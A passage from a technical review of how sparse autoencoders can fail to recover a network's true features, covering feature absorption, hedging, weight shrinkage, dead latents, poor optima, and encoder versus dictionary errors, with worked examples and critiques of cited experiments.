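A sparsity penalty can favour the wrong atoms even with enough latents and perfect reconstruction. For example, suppose the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular unit directions p and c, and each has weight 1 when active. The second is never active without the first. For simplicity, we assume that half the S-words in the data are "short".

| Atoms | Code for other S-words | Code for "short" | Mean active latents | Mean L1 cost |
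|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.21 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is higher for the true pair under either L0 or L1. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct "short" only with the second pair. In that pair, the latent for "starts with S" is off for "short", even though the word starts with S.

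Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof lets the joint atom have length √2, which makes the mean L1 penalty 1. At length 1 the penalty is 1.21, but absorption still lowers the loss, however rare the child feature is. If a share q of S-words are "short", the mean L1 penalty with length-1 atoms is 1 + q without absorption and 1 + 0.41q with it.

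They tested the prediction with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could be active only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, absorption was weaker but still occurred.

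The "short" example comes from a real SAE, trained on the third layer of Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it didn't activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Its atom had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. Setting this latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S when the model was asked for the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

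So the model stored the first letter of "short" along a direction and used it, even though the latent a researcher would naturally check did not activate. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted, since their measure only includes cases where a single latent accounts for most of the effect and the main latent is completely off.

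*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains why absorption gives a stable solution. Dorrell's conditions for an optimum rule out a parent and child pair, and absorption replaces the pair with two categories that never overlap, such as "short" and "other S-words". In a check of 3,700 features in an SAE for GPT-2 small, no pair broke these conditions on the SAE's training data. Some pairs did when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French and German text and to code. The absence of parent and child latents on the training data is therefore little evidence about whether GPT-2 has parent and child features.

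More latents make this worse. If an activation uses two perpendicular atoms at weight 1, such as "red" and "triangle", replacing them with one atom along their sum reduces the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. Dorrell shows that, as the dictionary grows without limit, an optimal solution gives every separate direction in the data its own atom.

### Hedging

If an SAE has too few latents, it may have one for a feature but none for a correlated feature, and it can then reduce its error by mixing both features in the one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this with two perpendicular features and a single latent.

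In one of their cases, a parent feature is active alone in 30% of inputs and together with its child in 10%. Suppose the latent's atom has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the parent's direction, and the encoder projects onto it. The expected squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The true parent direction, θ = 0, gives 0.10, while the minimum is about 0.07, at θ = 17 degrees. A sparsity penalty does not correct the tilt, because the child never occurs without the parent, so tilting the latent does not make it active more often.

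The outcome in training depended on how the two features were related:

- When they were independent, the latent matched the first feature exactly, and the decoder's offset took on the average amount of the second.
- When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty and separated them under a strong one.
- When they were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help.

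SAEs with a latent for each feature learned both correlated pairs correctly, so correlation alone was not enough to cause the failure. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder intact but changes its encoder so that the latent switches off when the child feature is present.

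Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it for another 250 million tokens. They gave an unextended copy the same extra training. If the old atoms had contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once new latents represent those features. They therefore measured how far the old atoms moved along the new atoms' directions and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the result was highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and still above zero at 65,536. Random directions are a lenient baseline because activations are concentrated in certain directions, which both old and new atoms tend to follow. The decline with width is therefore more convincing evidence of hedging than the fact that no SAE reached zero.

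Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a simple account of what mixing gains. Suppose features are perpendicular and active with weight 1, and every atom of an SAE is a true feature. Then

mean squared error + mean number of active latents = mean number of active features

because each extra active latent removes exactly one unit of error. In the "short" example the right-hand side is 1.5. The absorbing dictionary has no error and one active latent, for a total of 1, which no dictionary of true features can match. The size of the gain depends on how often features occur together.

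They also trained TopK SAEs on 20 synthetic features in six dimensions, varying the strength of a penalty on mixed atoms. At a given L0, SAEs with purer atoms had higher error. Twenty directions in six dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so the pattern does not depend on assuming that features are perpendicular.

### Weights that shrink or vanish

An objective can also distort the weights on correct atoms. If an SAE has a single atom of length 1 whose correct weight is m, training with an L1 penalty minimises (m − z)² + λz, which gives z = m − λ/2 when m is above λ/2. Features stronger than λ/2 therefore have their weights reduced by λ/2, and weaker features disappear from the code.

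Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that feature weights can shrink even without any penalty. They study SAEs that have no offsets and use the same directions in the encoder and decoder. In their first example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the weights 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly these directions as its atoms gives the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature's weight has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2, and the third's from 0.8 to 0.

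The SAE's code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the activation contains only the difference between the second and third weights. No method could recover the two weights separately from this activation alone, so the problem is not specific to the SAE.

In their second example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart, so equal weights cancel. The weights are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE's code is (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this loss is again unavoidable, because subtracting 0.3 from every weight leaves the activation unchanged. But that subtraction gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), which keeps the second feature, so the encoder causes its complete loss.

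Cui and colleagues prove that these problems go away when features are extremely sparse. If almost every input has at most one active feature, and no two feature directions have a positive cosine, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as features, that solution is unique up to reordering. They state a similar optimality result for less sparse features arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, but it cannot hold in general when the SAE has spare latents. For the three directions in the plane, an SAE with four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstructs every activation exactly. An SAE with the true directions and their matching encoder does not, so it would have the higher loss.

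### What each encoder assumes about features

The choice of encoder also restricts which features an SAE can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these restrictions from the region of activation space in which a latent can be active.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so these encoders suit features that a linear boundary can separate from the rest. Suppose a network uses a single direction for two categories, with a weight of 1 for the first, 2 for the second, and 0 for neither. Any latent that is active at 1 is also active at 0 or 2, so no latent can be active for the first category alone.

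A TopK latent is active when its projection is among the k largest. This suits features that differ in angle, including some that a single flat boundary could not separate. But k is the same for every input, so TopK implicitly assumes that all features need the same number of dimensions, even though days of the week arranged in a circle need two and a yes-or-no property needs one.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data, on real activations in a semi-synthetic setting, and on large natural datasets. SAEs missed features whose shape did not match their encoder's assumptions. SpaDE, a new encoder that allows for both curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, found features that the others had missed. A researcher who gets a null result from one type of SAE should therefore try another before drawing conclusions about the network. But some of these feature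 shapes also conflict with the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, so that form can be false even when a mismatched encoder caused the null result.

The usual loss also assumes that the codes of different inputs are independent. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) examine this assumption in vision models, which divide an image into small squares called patches and compute an activation for each. They prove that shuffling the patches together with their codes leaves the SAE's loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favour one atom that covers a whole staircase over several that each cover scattered pieces of it. But neighbouring patches are related. In the vision model DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than random patches from the same image did.

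Spatial-SAE, an alternative to standard SAEs, divides each code into a part that should vary smoothly between neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. It recovered the true features better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but the test favoured the method because the synthetic data had the same smooth and local parts that it assumes. On DINOv2, its features also matched visual concepts better, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

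### Remedies and what they show about the cause

The nested groups of latents in a Matryoshka SAE discourage absorption. Suppose the first group contains only the latent for "starts with S". If that latent is off for "short", the first group leaves a squared error of 2 on that word, compared with 1 if it is on. Unless the sparsity penalty is large, this extra error adds more to the loss than absorption removes.

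But a group with one latent is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. When half the S-words are "short", the direction that minimises the first group's error lies 32 degrees from the true parent, towards the child. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training exchanges one problem for the other. They improved the features by adjusting each group's weight in the loss, but neither problem disappeared.

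Cui and colleagues give less weight to errors in the activation dimensions where more features overlap, because a low error there is weak evidence that the code is right. They report that this made features purer and easier to interpret. This weighting cannot restore information that the activation lacks, as in their example with opposite directions.

All of these remedies change the training procedure but not the network's activations. If an expected feature appears after such a change, its earlier absence was no evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The feature's appearance supports the hypothesis less strongly, because a new objective brings its own assumptions. A spatial penalty, for example, favours atoms that cover regions, whether or not the network uses them. On synthetic data, a comparison with the true features can show whether the new feature is real. On a real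 model, researchers need a separate test of whether the network uses the feature, like the one that traced the first letter of "short" to an unexpected latent.

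## When training stops at a poor solution

Even when the true features would give an SAE its lowest possible loss, training can end at a different solution. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and it stops making progress once no small step reduces it. The solution it reaches depends on the starting weights and the step size as well as the objective. A training procedure has an implicit bias if factors other than the objective make it tend to reach some solutions rather than others.

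### Two features and one working latent

Tang and colleagues give a small example in which a TopK SAE with two latents and k = 1 reconstructs two features. The features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is active alone with weight 1. If each feature had its own latent, the loss would be zero. Suppose instead that the first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½), and the second latent's weights are all zero. The first latent then takes the value 1 for either feature, so the SAE reconstructs both as (½, ½). The squared error is ½ for each feature, so the total loss is 1.

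Every gradient at this point is zero. Moving the atom towards (1, 0) would improve the reconstruction of the first feature exactly as much as it would worsen that of the second. Raising the latent's value for the first feature would bring one entry of the reconstruction closer to 1 and move the other away from 0 by the same amount. Small changes to the second latent have no effect, because the first is still selected instead on both inputs. No SAE with a single working latent can get the loss below 1 here, since one atom cannot reconstruct two perpendicular directions.

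Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. Their theorem covers any division of the features into groups where at least one group has two or more features and an encoder could give each group its own latent. For every such division, there is a point with exactly that grouping and a loss above zero, at which changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. The theorem does not establish whether changing both together would lower it, or how often training ends at such a point. Tang and colleagues also use the theorem to explain absorption. But absorption can lower the loss, as in the "short" example, and when it does, better training would not remove it.

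### Latents that never activate

The second latent in this example is dead, meaning it is not active on any input. A dead latent receives no gradient on its own weights, so it cannot recover unless something else changes. One remedy is resampling, in which researchers periodically reset dead latents during training to point towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly. If they reset the second latent so that it takes the value 1.1 for the second feature, with the atom (0, 1), its value exceeds the first latent's on that input and the error there falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The first latent then only has to fit one feature, and training can reduce the loss to zero.

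Tang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by training SAEs with 131,072 latents for 30,000 steps. Resampling after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss, so the run without resampling had missed a better solution. The lower loss does not show that the new atoms are closer to the model's own features.

Feature anchoring instead ties some latents to known directions. In the two-feature example, anchoring the first latent to (1, 0) would stop it from mixing the features, but the second latent would stay dead. The error would be 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so the loss would still be 1. Anchoring also failed to fix the ReLU SAEs in Tang and colleagues' benchmark.

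They also tested anchoring on CLIP image embeddings, using the averages for 30 ImageNet categories as anchors. The share of category averages that the SAEs matched rose from 0 to about 24%. This is weak evidence of recovery, because category averages probably resemble each other, so a latent anchored to one category could match another without having learned anything about it.

Latents can also be dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to dimensions of the activation that have a large, nearly constant value on every input. If a latent has encoder weights w and the average activation is μ, its value before the ReLU is

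w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ)

Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension gets a nearly constant contribution of about −10, which the other dimensions can rarely offset, so it almost never activates. With a weight of +0.01, it is active on every input.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For randomly initialised latents and 100,000 inputs, they derive that the share with permanently negative values is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is close to zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5, and 42% at γ = 20. TopK SAEs lose even more latents, because those with the largest constants are selected on every input in place of others. Across 454 combinations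 of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead from negative values, and 0.89 with the share dead because they were never in the top k.

Training repairs this slowly. The SAEs in these experiments subtract a trainable offset before encoding, and latents whose values are always negative revive only as the offset approaches μ. At γ of 30 or more, the offset had covered only 50 to 70% of the distance to μ after two million steps, and 75 to 90% of latents were still dead. AuxK, a common remedy that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, did not speed this up, because it also gives no gradient to latents with negative values.

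Starting the offset at the centre of the activations solved the problem. On synthetic data with γ = 40, it raised the average best cosine between true and learned features from 0.38 to 0.97 and cut the reconstruction error by a factor of ten. The data and the objective were the same, so the worse result came from the starting point alone. On the protein model ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents had good detectors for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents had good detectors for only 73. A researcher using only the uncentred SAE might have concluded that ESM3 lacked directions for at least 27 concepts that the centred SAE found.

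Outliers are a less likely explanation for a null result on a language model, because Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. Centring was not enough for the genomic model Evo 1, where four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, so they also had to rescale the activations to make all components vary equally.

### What a proof of recovery assumes

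Training can provably find the true features under some conditions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use an algorithm with no sparsity penalty, which instead adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. They prove that a simplified version recovers every feature direction with high probability. The proof makes four main assumptions about the data:

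- Each activation is a non-negative weighted sum of a few features, and the number active at once does not grow with the total number of features, n.
- The feature directions are random.
- All features are about equally common, up to a modest factor, and often have substantial weights.
- Of the inputs that contain one feature, a share far below 1/√n also contain any given other feature.

For a model with a million features, 1/√n is 0.1%, so the last assumption would fail if even one French sentence in a thousand were a question.

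The proof also uses a simplified algorithm in which the offsets stay fixed, the encoder and decoder share their weights, and a smooth function replaces ReLU. The SAE's output is so small that the latents do not affect each other's training. The SAE must also be very wide. With three equally strong features active per input, it needs at least roughly n^2.5 latents for n features, or about a million for 256 features.

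In simulations where latents could affect each other, much narrower SAEs recovered every feature. Using 256 features in 48 dimensions and 2,048 latents, Chen and colleagues also varied how often features occurred together. Recovery dropped sharply as the co-occurrence share approached 1/√n. Their result shows that superposition alone doesn't necessarily make training fail, but it doesn't guarantee success for the usual ReLU or TopK SAEs.

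### An experiment with no recoveries and no merges

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses the open problem of when every optimal dictionary under the L1 objective contains the true directions of features that occur together, and when it merges some of them. Levine's related research agenda, in the MAIS collection, includes a theorem that the optimal dictionary for two features, a parent and its child, is an absorbing pair like the one in the "short" example. The theorem assumes that every activation gets the best possible code, with no encoder involved.

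The agenda also specifies an experiment, problem O43, to find out what trained SAEs do when there are many features. Alexis Plascencia carried out part of it in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The data come from 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is active with probability 1/32, and active features have weights between 1 and 2. In some settings, a share of the 128 possible pairs are nested, which means that the child is active only when its parent is. The SAEs have a ReLU encoder, atoms of length 1, and no offset in the decoder. Training minimises the average of

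½‖h − Dẑ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁

over 262,144 samples, where ‖ẑ‖₁ is the L1 penalty.

The full design has 165 settings, combining eleven shares of nested pairs, five values of λ, and three SAE sizes (128, 256 and 512 latents). Plascencia trained 20 SAEs in each of ten settings with the specified full-batch procedure. A run counted as a recovery if every feature had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. An atom counted as a merge if it was within 0.05 of a weighted sum of two features but not close to either one.

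None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merged atom. Five of the ten settings show the range of results, averaged over 20 runs:

| Latents | λ | Nested pairs | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of 0.90 or more | Code density relative to the true codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.472 | 2.2 | 13.2 times |
| 256 | 0.003 | 50% | 0.727 | 23.1 | 19.0 times |
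| 256 | 0.01 | none | 0.580 | 0.0 | 15.3 times |
| 256 | 0.01 | all | 0.473 | 0.2 | 27.9 times |
| 512 | 0.001 | 50% | 0.712 | 34.3 | 9.9 times |

For comparison, 256 random atoms would give a median best cosine of about 0.35, so the SAEs had learned something about the features. But only 215 of the 51,200 features across all the runs had their own atom at the 0.95 threshold. The reconstruction error was at most about a thousandth of that of an SAE that always outputs zero. With no nested pairs, about 123 latents were active per input, compared with 8 true features. This counts every latent with a value above 10⁻⁸, so some may have contributed almost nothing.

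The atoms may have been impure even though there were no merges, because a merge is defined by two features and an atom that mixes five does not meet that definition. Nesting can't be the main cause of the failure, because the SAEs failed equally when all features were independent. The effect of nesting is hard to isolate, since nested children are also 32 times rarer than other features.

### What the two checks rule out

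Plascencia made two further checks on the setting with the highest median cosine (second row of the table). One doubled the training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates, which raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729 and produced no recoveries or merges. This makes it unlikely that the runs in that setting just needed more training, though other settings might have behaved differently.

The other check replaced full-dataset updates with random batches of 4,096 samples, which is closer to how researchers usually train SAEs. The median cosine reached 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and then stayed flat. The method was 64 times faster, so Plascencia used it to train 20 SAEs in each of the 165 settings. None of these 3,300 runs produced a recovery or a merge. A third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features, so only the other 2,200 failures are informative.

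This rules out the unusual full-dataset updates as the cause. It doesn't rule out the optimisation path, because both versions used Adam with the same step size and the same kind of random start. Plascencia at one point describes the outcome as a property of the objective, the data and the encoder, which is a stronger claim than the check supports. In the discussion, Plascencia is more careful and lists the encoder, the large number of features, the finite sample and the optimisation path as possible reasons the result differs from the two-feature theorem.

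The cause is therefore still unknown. These solutions may score better on the objective than the correct one, the encoder may be unable to express the right codes, there may be too little data, or training may fail to find a better solution. When no features are nested, too little data seems the least likely cause, because each feature is active in about 8,000 training samples. However, nobody has repeated the experiment with more data.

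A comparison with the true dictionary is missing, because Plascencia never scored that dictionary under the training objective. A researcher could make the comparison by fixing the decoder's atoms at the 256 true directions, training only the encoder, and checking the final loss against that of the ordinary runs at the same λ.

A rough calculation suggests that the true dictionary might have a higher loss than one unrelated to the features. An SAE can reconstruct these activations perfectly with 128 latents, using one latent to encode the positive part of each of the 64 dimensions and another to encode the negative part. With no nested pairs, the entries of its codes add up to about 27 on average, compared with 12 for the true codes, so its loss is about 27λ. To beat it, an SAE with the true atoms and codes of about the right size has to keep the reconstruction term below 15λ. Even at the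 largest λ, this limit is only 0.15, whereas an SAE that always outputs zero has a reconstruction term of about 9.3. Projecting an activation onto the true directions would give each weight a typical error of about 0.5, because the directions overlap. A trained encoder could do better, but perhaps not by enough, in which case the SAEs would achieve a lower loss by not learning the true features.

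### Checks that expose an implicit bias

Training from several random seeds is the easiest check, provided that researchers compare the losses as well as the atoms. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that agreement between the decoders of different runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary in synthetic tests. But agreement can still mislead in any one test. Plascencia's runs all reached wrong solutions, even though their losses agreed to three decimal places.

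Longer training helps only if researchers track the atoms as well as the loss. In Plascencia's runs, the reconstruction error dropped sharply within a few thousand updates, while the L1 term kept falling very slowly as the atoms rotated. Stopping when the reconstruction error levelled off would have ended training before the atoms had settled.

It makes sense to vary more than the batch size when changing the optimiser. The experiments with centring and resampling show that the step size, the starting offset and the treatment of dead latents can also affect where training ends. If a different procedure reaches a lower loss with the same objective and the same kind of SAE, the problem was in the original procedure.

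On synthetic data, researchers can also start training at the true dictionary, with an encoder already fitted to it. If the atoms drift away while the loss falls, a different dictionary has a lower loss, as when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 too low. If the atoms stay, and the loss is lower than in runs from random starts, those runs stopped at a worse solution. The loss comparison is needed because the true dictionary could itself be a local optimum with a higher loss than another one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives conditions that help predict which features will be stable. Researchers can then start runs at increasing distances from the true dictionary to measure how close a run must start to find it.

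A researcher who suspects that an SAE missed a particular feature can anchor one latent to a labelled probe's direction, train the SAE, remove the anchor, and continue training. This is a substitute for starting at the language model's true dictionary, which nobody can do. If the latent keeps its direction and the final loss is lower than that of an unanchored SAE with the same amount of training, the original run missed a better solution. If the latent drifts away, either the objective does not favour that direction or the probe's direction differs from the feature's.

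## Separating a bad dictionary from a bad encoder

When an SAE gives an input the wrong code, either its atoms point in the wrong directions or its encoder assigns the wrong weights to good atoms. To find out which, a researcher can keep the SAE's dictionary and replace its encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best code for each input separately. If the codes become correct, the encoder was the problem. If they stay wrong, but the same algorithm succeeds with the true dictionary, the SAE's dictionary was the problem. The test with the true dictionary is called an oracle, and it is possible only with synthetic data, where the true dictionary is known.

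### Searching for a code input by input

The usual search algorithm is FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009. For an activation h and a fixed dictionary D, it looks for the code ẑ that minimises the same loss as in Plascencia's experiment, ½‖h − Dẑ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁. It starts with every weight at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Rebuild the activation from the current code and subtract the result from h, which leaves an error.
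2. Take the inner product of each atom with the error, multiply it by a step size η, and add it to that atom's weight.
3. Move every weight towards zero by ηλ, and set any weight that would cross zero to exactly zero.
4. Push the weights a little further in the direction they have just moved, which speeds up the next round.

For the French question in the four-neuron layer, with the activation (4, 1, 1, 1), λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the weights develop as follows:

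| Round | French | Sport, money and computer code (each) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.45 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Final | 2.93 | 0 | 1.93 |

The first round is the same calculation as one pass through a ReLU encoder, and it makes all five features appear active. In later rounds, the weight on "question" accounts for most of what the last three neurons contain, so the three false weights shrink and reach zero in round five. The final weights fall slightly short of the true 3 and 2 because of the L1 penalty. An encoder that projected onto the same atoms and kept the top two gave 4 and 3.5.

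FISTA can't get stuck at a poor code, because its objective is convex. It also isn't trained, so unfamiliar combinations of features are no harder for it than familiar ones. But it typically takes 100 to 300 iterations per input, whereas an SAE takes one pass. The amortisation gap is the accuracy an SAE loses by using one fixed encoder for every input. Mencattini and colleagues note in their work on visual concepts that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

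### What a single pass cannot compute

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual SAE encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, is not expressive enough to recover the feature activations, even if the SAE has the true dictionary. The theorem applies when a layer has more features than dimensions and any two features can be active together.

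No such encoder can give every input exactly the right code. Suppose one did. Before the ReLU, each latent is a linear function of the activation, so its value for two features together is the sum of its values for each alone. When a "French" feature of weight 3 is active, the "French" latent must be 3 whether or not "question" is also active, so "question" must contribute zero to it. The same holds for every pair of features, so the encoder matrix times the dictionary must be the identity matrix. With N features, the identity has rank N, but the product has rank at most d, the number of dimensions in the activation, and d is less than N.

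O'Neill and colleagues note that their proof doesn't rule out an encoder that is right on most inputs, or nearly right on all of them. It also doesn't cover encoders that have several layers or refine their answer over several rounds. The theorem doesn't quantify the gap.

They measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. All methods used the true dictionary and were scored by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between their codes and the true feature weights. An encoder with an extra hidden layer had an MCC nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's, and per-input optimisation scored highest. Part of per-input optimisation's lead may come from its objective, since they state a sparsity penalty for it but not for the two encoders. In a separate test, they removed this difference by training encoders directly on the true codes, and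 the extra layer again helped. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

### How many dimensions each method needs

An approximate answer from a single pass might be good enough if the layer had plenty of dimensions. Garg and colleagues calculate how many are needed when a layer stores N features and at most k are active at once. A non-linear method can recover every code exactly if the layer has about k ln(N/k) dimensions. For a linear probe to read each feature, the layer needs at least about (k²/ln k) ln(N/k) dimensions, and k² ln N is enough.

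The k² comes from interference. A probe's output contains its own feature plus a small contribution from each other active feature. To keep the total interference below a tolerance ε with k features active, each contribution should be below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k². Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions can avoid this. If the layer has too few dimensions, then for at least one probe, 2k other features each contribute more than 1/k in magnitude. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so some combination of k features makes the probe give the wrong answer.

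Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply both formulas to a layer with a million features, 100 of them active:

- Non-linear recovery needs about 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions.
- Linear reading needs about (10,000/ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000 dimensions.

Many language models have layers of about 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the first and far too few for the second. Both numbers ignore constant factors, which can be large. With the constants in Garg and colleagues' construction and a tolerance of ½, the linear method would need about 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than one per feature.

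A linear probe can therefore fail even when the network represents the feature linearly, as the example of two features stored in a single number also showed. However, the bound applies to the worst combination of features, and typical combinations are much easier to probe. In 4,096 dimensions with random directions and 100 active features of weight 1, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a probe with its threshold at ½ would be wrong on only about 0.07% of inputs. Interference alone is thus a poor explanation for a probe failing badly on ordinary text, unless the network's directions overlap much more than random ones do.

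The same error rate is far more damaging to an SAE. With a million latents, a 0.07% error rate produces about 700 false activations per input, compared with 100 true ones. Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and a ReLU does not change the k² growth for binary features, as long as k is below √N. Their result therefore applies to the encoder of a ReLU SAE as well as to linear probes.

### Checking that the problem has a solution

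Even the best non-linear method fails if too many features are active. Before blaming an SAE for a failure on synthetic data, a researcher should check that an oracle could have succeeded. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the condition

δ ≥ Cρ ln(1/ρ)

where δ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, ρ is the share of features that are active, and C is a constant. They ran FISTA with the true dictionary and varied the number of dimensions. Recovery rose sharply to near perfection at a point consistent with C ≈ 2. They measured this for 50, 100 and 200 features with three, five or ten active, using random directions and no noise. The value could be different for the correlated directions of a trained network.

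The experiment that produced no recoveries and no merges had 256 features, 64 dimensions and an average of eight active features. This gives δ = 64/256 = 0.25 and ρ = 8/256 ≈ 0.031, so the right-hand side is 2 × 0.031 × ln 32 ≈ 0.22, and the condition holds narrowly. But the number of active features varied between inputs, and about 28% of inputs had ten or more, which is too many to meet the condition. An oracle should therefore have recovered most, but perhaps not all, of the codes.

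According to the formula for linear reading, this experiment needed about 107 dimensions, but only 64 were available. A ReLU encoder could therefore have had trouble even with the true atoms, which fits the earlier estimate that the true dictionary might have had the higher training loss.

Compressed sensing, the theory behind these formulas, assumes that the dictionary is already known, as Klindt and colleagues point out. Passing the check therefore does not mean that an SAE could have learned the dictionary.

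### A test with new combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their main experiments to find out which part of an SAE fails when familiar features appear in new combinations. In their smallest example, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, which is the only pair in the test data. Feature 1 never appears without feature 2 in training, so a method can seem to detect feature 1 while partly relying on feature 2.

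The larger experiments follow the same plan. Each input has k active features with weights between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compresses them into fewer dimensions. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. The researchers measured MCC on both familiar and new combinations. They also trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1's weight was above 0.5.

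They compared five approaches:

- SAEs of several types, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK
- FISTA with the dictionary from a trained SAE
- FISTA with its own learned dictionary (DL-FISTA), which alternates between finding codes and improving the atoms
- FISTA with the true dictionary, as the oracle
- a linear probe on the activations themselves

The oracle succeeded at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, and its classifier was about 97% accurate on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the oracle's MCC at 0.95 or higher in their results but at 0.83 or higher in their conclusion. The first figure may refer to familiar combinations and the second to new ones, since each appears beside results of that kind. They do not explain the difference, and their corrigendum changes only the presentation of one table. Even 0.83 is far above what most of the SAEs achieved, so the discrepancy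 does not affect the main comparison.

### Replacing the encoder

With ten active features and 5,000 training inputs, the SAEs' codes had an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4. FISTA scored about the same when it used the SAEs' dictionaries. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of from zero made no difference after 100 rounds, as expected with a convex objective. DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 where there were few enough features for it to learn one.

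The oracle succeeds, while the SAE with a replaced encoder fails. Both use the same algorithm and differ only in their dictionaries, so the SAE's dictionary must be the main fault. With 5,000 features, its learned atoms matched the true atoms poorly, with an average cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.35. The learned atoms had the correct lengths, and rescaling them did not help.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' summary states this result too strongly. They first ran FISTA with a penalty 1,000 times the one they had used to train the SAEs. When they tried a range of penalties, the best one raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 features. Replacing the encoder therefore helped, but it closed only a small part of the gap to the oracle.

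The encoders also activated the wrong latents. With 5,000 features, ten of them active per input, ReLU SAEs activated about 120 latents, and fewer than 1% of those were correct. TopK SAEs activated the right number, but only about 3% were correct. Keeping the latents the SAE activated and recomputing the best weights for them lowered the MCC. These failures are not separate evidence against the encoder, because no set of latents is correct when the dictionary's atoms are wrong.

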